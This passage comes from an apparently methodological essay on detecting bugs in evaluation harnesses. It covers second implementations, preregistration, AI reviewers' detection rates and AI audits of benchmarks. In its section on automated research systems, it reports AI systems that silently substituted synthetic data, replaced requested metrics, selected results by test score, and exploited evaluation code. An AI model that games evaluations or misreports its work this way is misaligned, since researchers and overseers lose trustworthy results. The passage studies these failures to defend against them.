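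The result is less discouraging for a researcher looking for bugs than for an engineer who relies on the vote, because a single disagreement is enough to alert the researcher. The mistake about angles made one version fail on 231 inputs and another on only 37 of those, so on the other 194 it affected only one of the two. Four versions shared another mistake, comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles. It made each of them fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times.

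A researcher should therefore compare two graders question by question, since two different sets of mistakes can add up to the same total. Even then, the comparison can't expose a mistake that affects both programs identically. Suppose there is a 10% chance that both programmers misread the task in the same way, and each also has a 10% chance of making a slip of her own. The first program is wrong with probability

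1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.

If the second program gives the same result as the first, and independent mistakes never produce matching results, the chance of an error falls to 10%. Adding more programs based on the same misreading won't lower it further.

Giving two programmers more detailed instructions makes their disagreements easier to interpret, but any mistake in the instructions is passed on to both. With loose instructions, they may disagree because they made different reasonable choices. Silberzahn and Uhlmann (2015) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty of the teams found a statistically significant link. One compromise is to give the second programmer the raw replies and a written definition of the metric, but none of the original code.

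Shape of Code points out that language models have made it much cheaper to write extra versions of a program. But versions written by one model are unlikely to be independent, and Otterson cites research arguing that different models increasingly make the same errors.

### What preregistration fixes

Researchers *preregister* a study by recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the results. This makes it harder to try many analyses and report the most flattering one. It also leaves a record of what they expected, which is missing from most of the cases described so far. But preregistration doesn't test the code. Otterson registered a plan and enforced it in software, and the harness still produced the false result of 217 to 0.

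A plan can also preserve a flaw in the design. In Otterson's first experiment, each arm generated its own initial tests, although one model's initial tests had killed between 50 and 168 mutants in five attempts at the same project. A review by another AI model pointed out that luck in this first step could therefore favour either arm. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, the preregistered checkers produced only false alarms.

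That study's registration had one useful safeguard, which allowed the hypothesis to count as refuted only if arm A averaged at least half a defect per repository. Arm A had none, so the study could not treat the absence of defects as evidence against the hypothesis. A safety study could adopt a similar rule and accept a result of "no harmful replies" only if the harness has passed a positive control.

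Researchers who find a bug after registering their code should fix it and report the results with and without the fix. *Flexible Yet Fair* recommends blinding in addition to preregistration. A blinded analyst can't see which choice would help her hypothesis, so she can still respond to problems the plan didn't anticipate, such as thousands of unreadable replies.

### How much AI reviewers catch

Researchers can measure an AI reviewer's detection rate by planting errors in papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors across 30 papers, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. The errors included wrong signs in equations, numbers that contradicted each other and misreported citations. They gave the papers to twelve reviewing systems, and a panel of three language models decided whether each review had identified the planted error.

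The best system caught 71% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, and another caught 81% in the machine learning papers. Two small models trained for reviewing caught less than 3% in either field. The table gives detection rates on the astrophysics papers for three general models, each tested with two prompts, a one-sentence request for a referee report and 978 lines of instructions.

| Model | One sentence | 978 lines |
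|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |

A clean review therefore means little unless the reader knows which system wrote it. Suppose a paper has a 20% chance of containing a serious error and the reviewer raises no false alarms. A clean review lowers that chance to 18% if the reviewer catches 12% of errors, and to 7% if it catches 71%.

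On unaltered papers, most of the systems had false-positive rates below 10%. Other models flag far more papers. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), Gemma 3 27B reported "clear errors" in almost every published article it was given, and GPT-OSS 120B did so for over 90% of the articles in six journals. These reports may often be correct, since the GPT-5 checker built by Bianchi and colleagues flagged at least one mistake in nearly every paper and most of its flags proved correct. But a model that reports errors in almost every paper can't help an editor decide which ones to investigate.

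It is also hard to tell which mistakes matter. Of the 263 mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues confirmed, their checker marked 76 as potentially substantive and the human reviewers marked 86, but only 62 were marked by both.

AI review may already be improving papers before publication. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) reports AI checks of 793 mathematics preprints. The checks found major errors in 5.95% of the 656 papers from before August 2026, but in only 1.46% of the 137 from August and September. The author, Tim Gehrunger, says many colleagues now run drafts through a model before posting them. That could explain the drop, but the lower rate comes from only two papers with major errors, and the mix of papers may have changed.

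All of these studies test whether a model can find errors in a paper's text. To find a bug that leaves the text consistent, a reviewer needs the code, the raw outputs or both.

### AI review of benchmarks and code

Each task in Terminal-Bench 2, a set of computing tasks for AI agents, had received an average of three hours of human review, and the developers had prompted an agent to try to cheat on every one. Gabor, in *Every Benchmark is Broken*, then gave Claude Opus 4.5 each task's instructions, files, reference solution and tests, and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how well the tests covered the task. It rated 15 tasks 3 or lower. Gabor checked those by hand and judged that they had real problems, while the tasks with higher ratings were generally fine. This is one person's judgement, but it suggests that a model can find faults in tests that careful people have missed.

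Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics from the research organisation Epoch AI. An AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to a notice of 11 May 2026 on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid, but waited for a thorough human review before releasing new scores.

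The corrected version appeared on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. The AI's detection rate can't be calculated from these figures, because the review was still under way in May and people took part in it.

*The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that all the models' scores rose but their ranking stayed similar. That fits with errors that mostly made correct answers count as wrong. If a model can solve a share a of the problems, and a share w have faulty answer keys, it scores about a(1 − w), so it loses a × w. With w at 42%, a model that can solve 10% of the problems loses about 4 points, while one that can solve 87% loses about 37. The errors therefore lowered scores only slightly while models were weak. The benchmark was designed to be exceptionally hard, so low scores also gave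 people little reason to check it, though Epoch AI's notices don't mention any forecast that those scores had matched.

Epoch AI had found a few errors before the audit. In January 2026 it corrected a faulty grader for one problem and the wording of two others, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Several models had been giving the correct answer to one of the misworded problems as it was written. Agreement among several models on an answer that the key rejects is a reason to check the key.

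In the model of surviving bugs, AI review reduces the number of bugs, while blinding makes the remaining ones less one-sided, so it makes sense to use both. If an AI reviewer catches 60% of the 44 survivors, whether or not their results look expected, about 18 bugs remain, and the results of 73% of them still match expectations. Withholding the hypothesis and the scores from the AI reviewer might also help, though none of these studies tests that.

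### AI systems that make the same mistakes

AI systems that run whole research projects can introduce the same kinds of error that AI reviewers look for. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which choose experiments, run them and write papers. They invented a task so that neither system could have seen the answers before. Each had to build a classifier to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes.

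In one experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in the test set. A perfect classifier should then score about 80%, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels in training. Neither system did so, but both sometimes replaced the supplied data with their own synthetic data, or used only part of it, without saying so in their papers. They also chose metrics arbitrarily. The choice could depend on the order in which the instructions listed the options, and the systems sometimes replaced the metric the user had asked for.

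Both systems also used test scores to choose which experiments to report, favouring those with high scores. Suppose a system tries ten equally good methods, each with a true accuracy of 70%, on 1,000 test items. By chance alone, the best will score about 72.2% on average. If a bug raises one method's score by five points, the system will probably report that method, just as Sakana's system kept the kernels that had exploited its evaluation code.

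Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model could detect such problems. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. They recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for research done by AI systems. The two systems studied date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes, but a paper will still omit most of what happened during the experiments.

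AI-written code can also fail silently when a person is in charge of the research. For *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*, Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2026) reviewed 126 studies and found that functional and stability bugs were reported most often. They also describe logical bugs, which let code run but produce incorrect results. In one survey they cite, programmers found misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and missed edge cases especially hard to diagnose. The parsing script has this kind of error, because its programmer assumed that nearly every reply would include "Final answer".

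A model may not be the best reviewer of its own code. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) tested eleven models and concluded that they don't catch their own bugs. Replacing human reviewers with agents could also leave gaps, since *PROBE* (2026) reports that leading coding agents find different bugs from those a project's maintainers fix. It is probably safer to have a different model review the code and logs, and then a person check what it flags.

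### The defences compared

The table compares these defences with sanity checks and known-answer tests. The entries are judgements based on the cases described so far, and the costs are rough estimates.

| Defence | Regime-limited errors | Success-mimicking errors | One-sided errors | Cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative control, such as a do-nothing agent | Rarely catches them | Sometimes | Sometimes, if run in both arms | Minutes to hours | Bugs that also return zero |
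| Positive control, such as a model that complies with every request | Rarely | Yes, if it uses the whole harness | Sometimes, if run in both arms | Hours | Errors that affect only middling scores |
| Inequalities between runs | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | A few extra runs | Wrong scores in the right order |
| Counts of parsed, graded and cut-off replies | Yes, if a count reflects the unwritten condition | Often | Yes, if split by arm | A few lines of code | Faults that nobody thought to count |
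| Known-answer test | Yes, if the planted values go beyond the expected range | Yes, if it plants something to find | Yes, if the planted arms differ as the real ones do | Hours to days | Assumptions shared by the code and the planted data |
| Mutation testing of the harness | Shows which ones the tests would miss | Same | Same | Computing time, plus sorting out harmless mutants | Misunderstandings of the whole task |
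| Blind analysis | Finds none, but evens out the checking | Same | Same, if the outputs don't reveal the arms | A second person or a script | Bugs that the planned checks miss |
| Rerunning released code | No | No | No | Usually low | Any bug in the released code |
| Second implementation from raw records | Yes, if the new formula is right | Yes, if the records show what the model received | Yes, if the records are complete | Days | Shared misreadings and missing records |
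| Preregistration | No | Only if the plan requires a positive control | No | Planning time | The code |
| AI review of the paper | Only if the numbers conflict | Only if the result looks impossible | Rarely | Low | Wrong numbers reported consistently |
| AI review of code and logs | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Low, plus human checks of the flags | Mistakes that the reviewer would also make |
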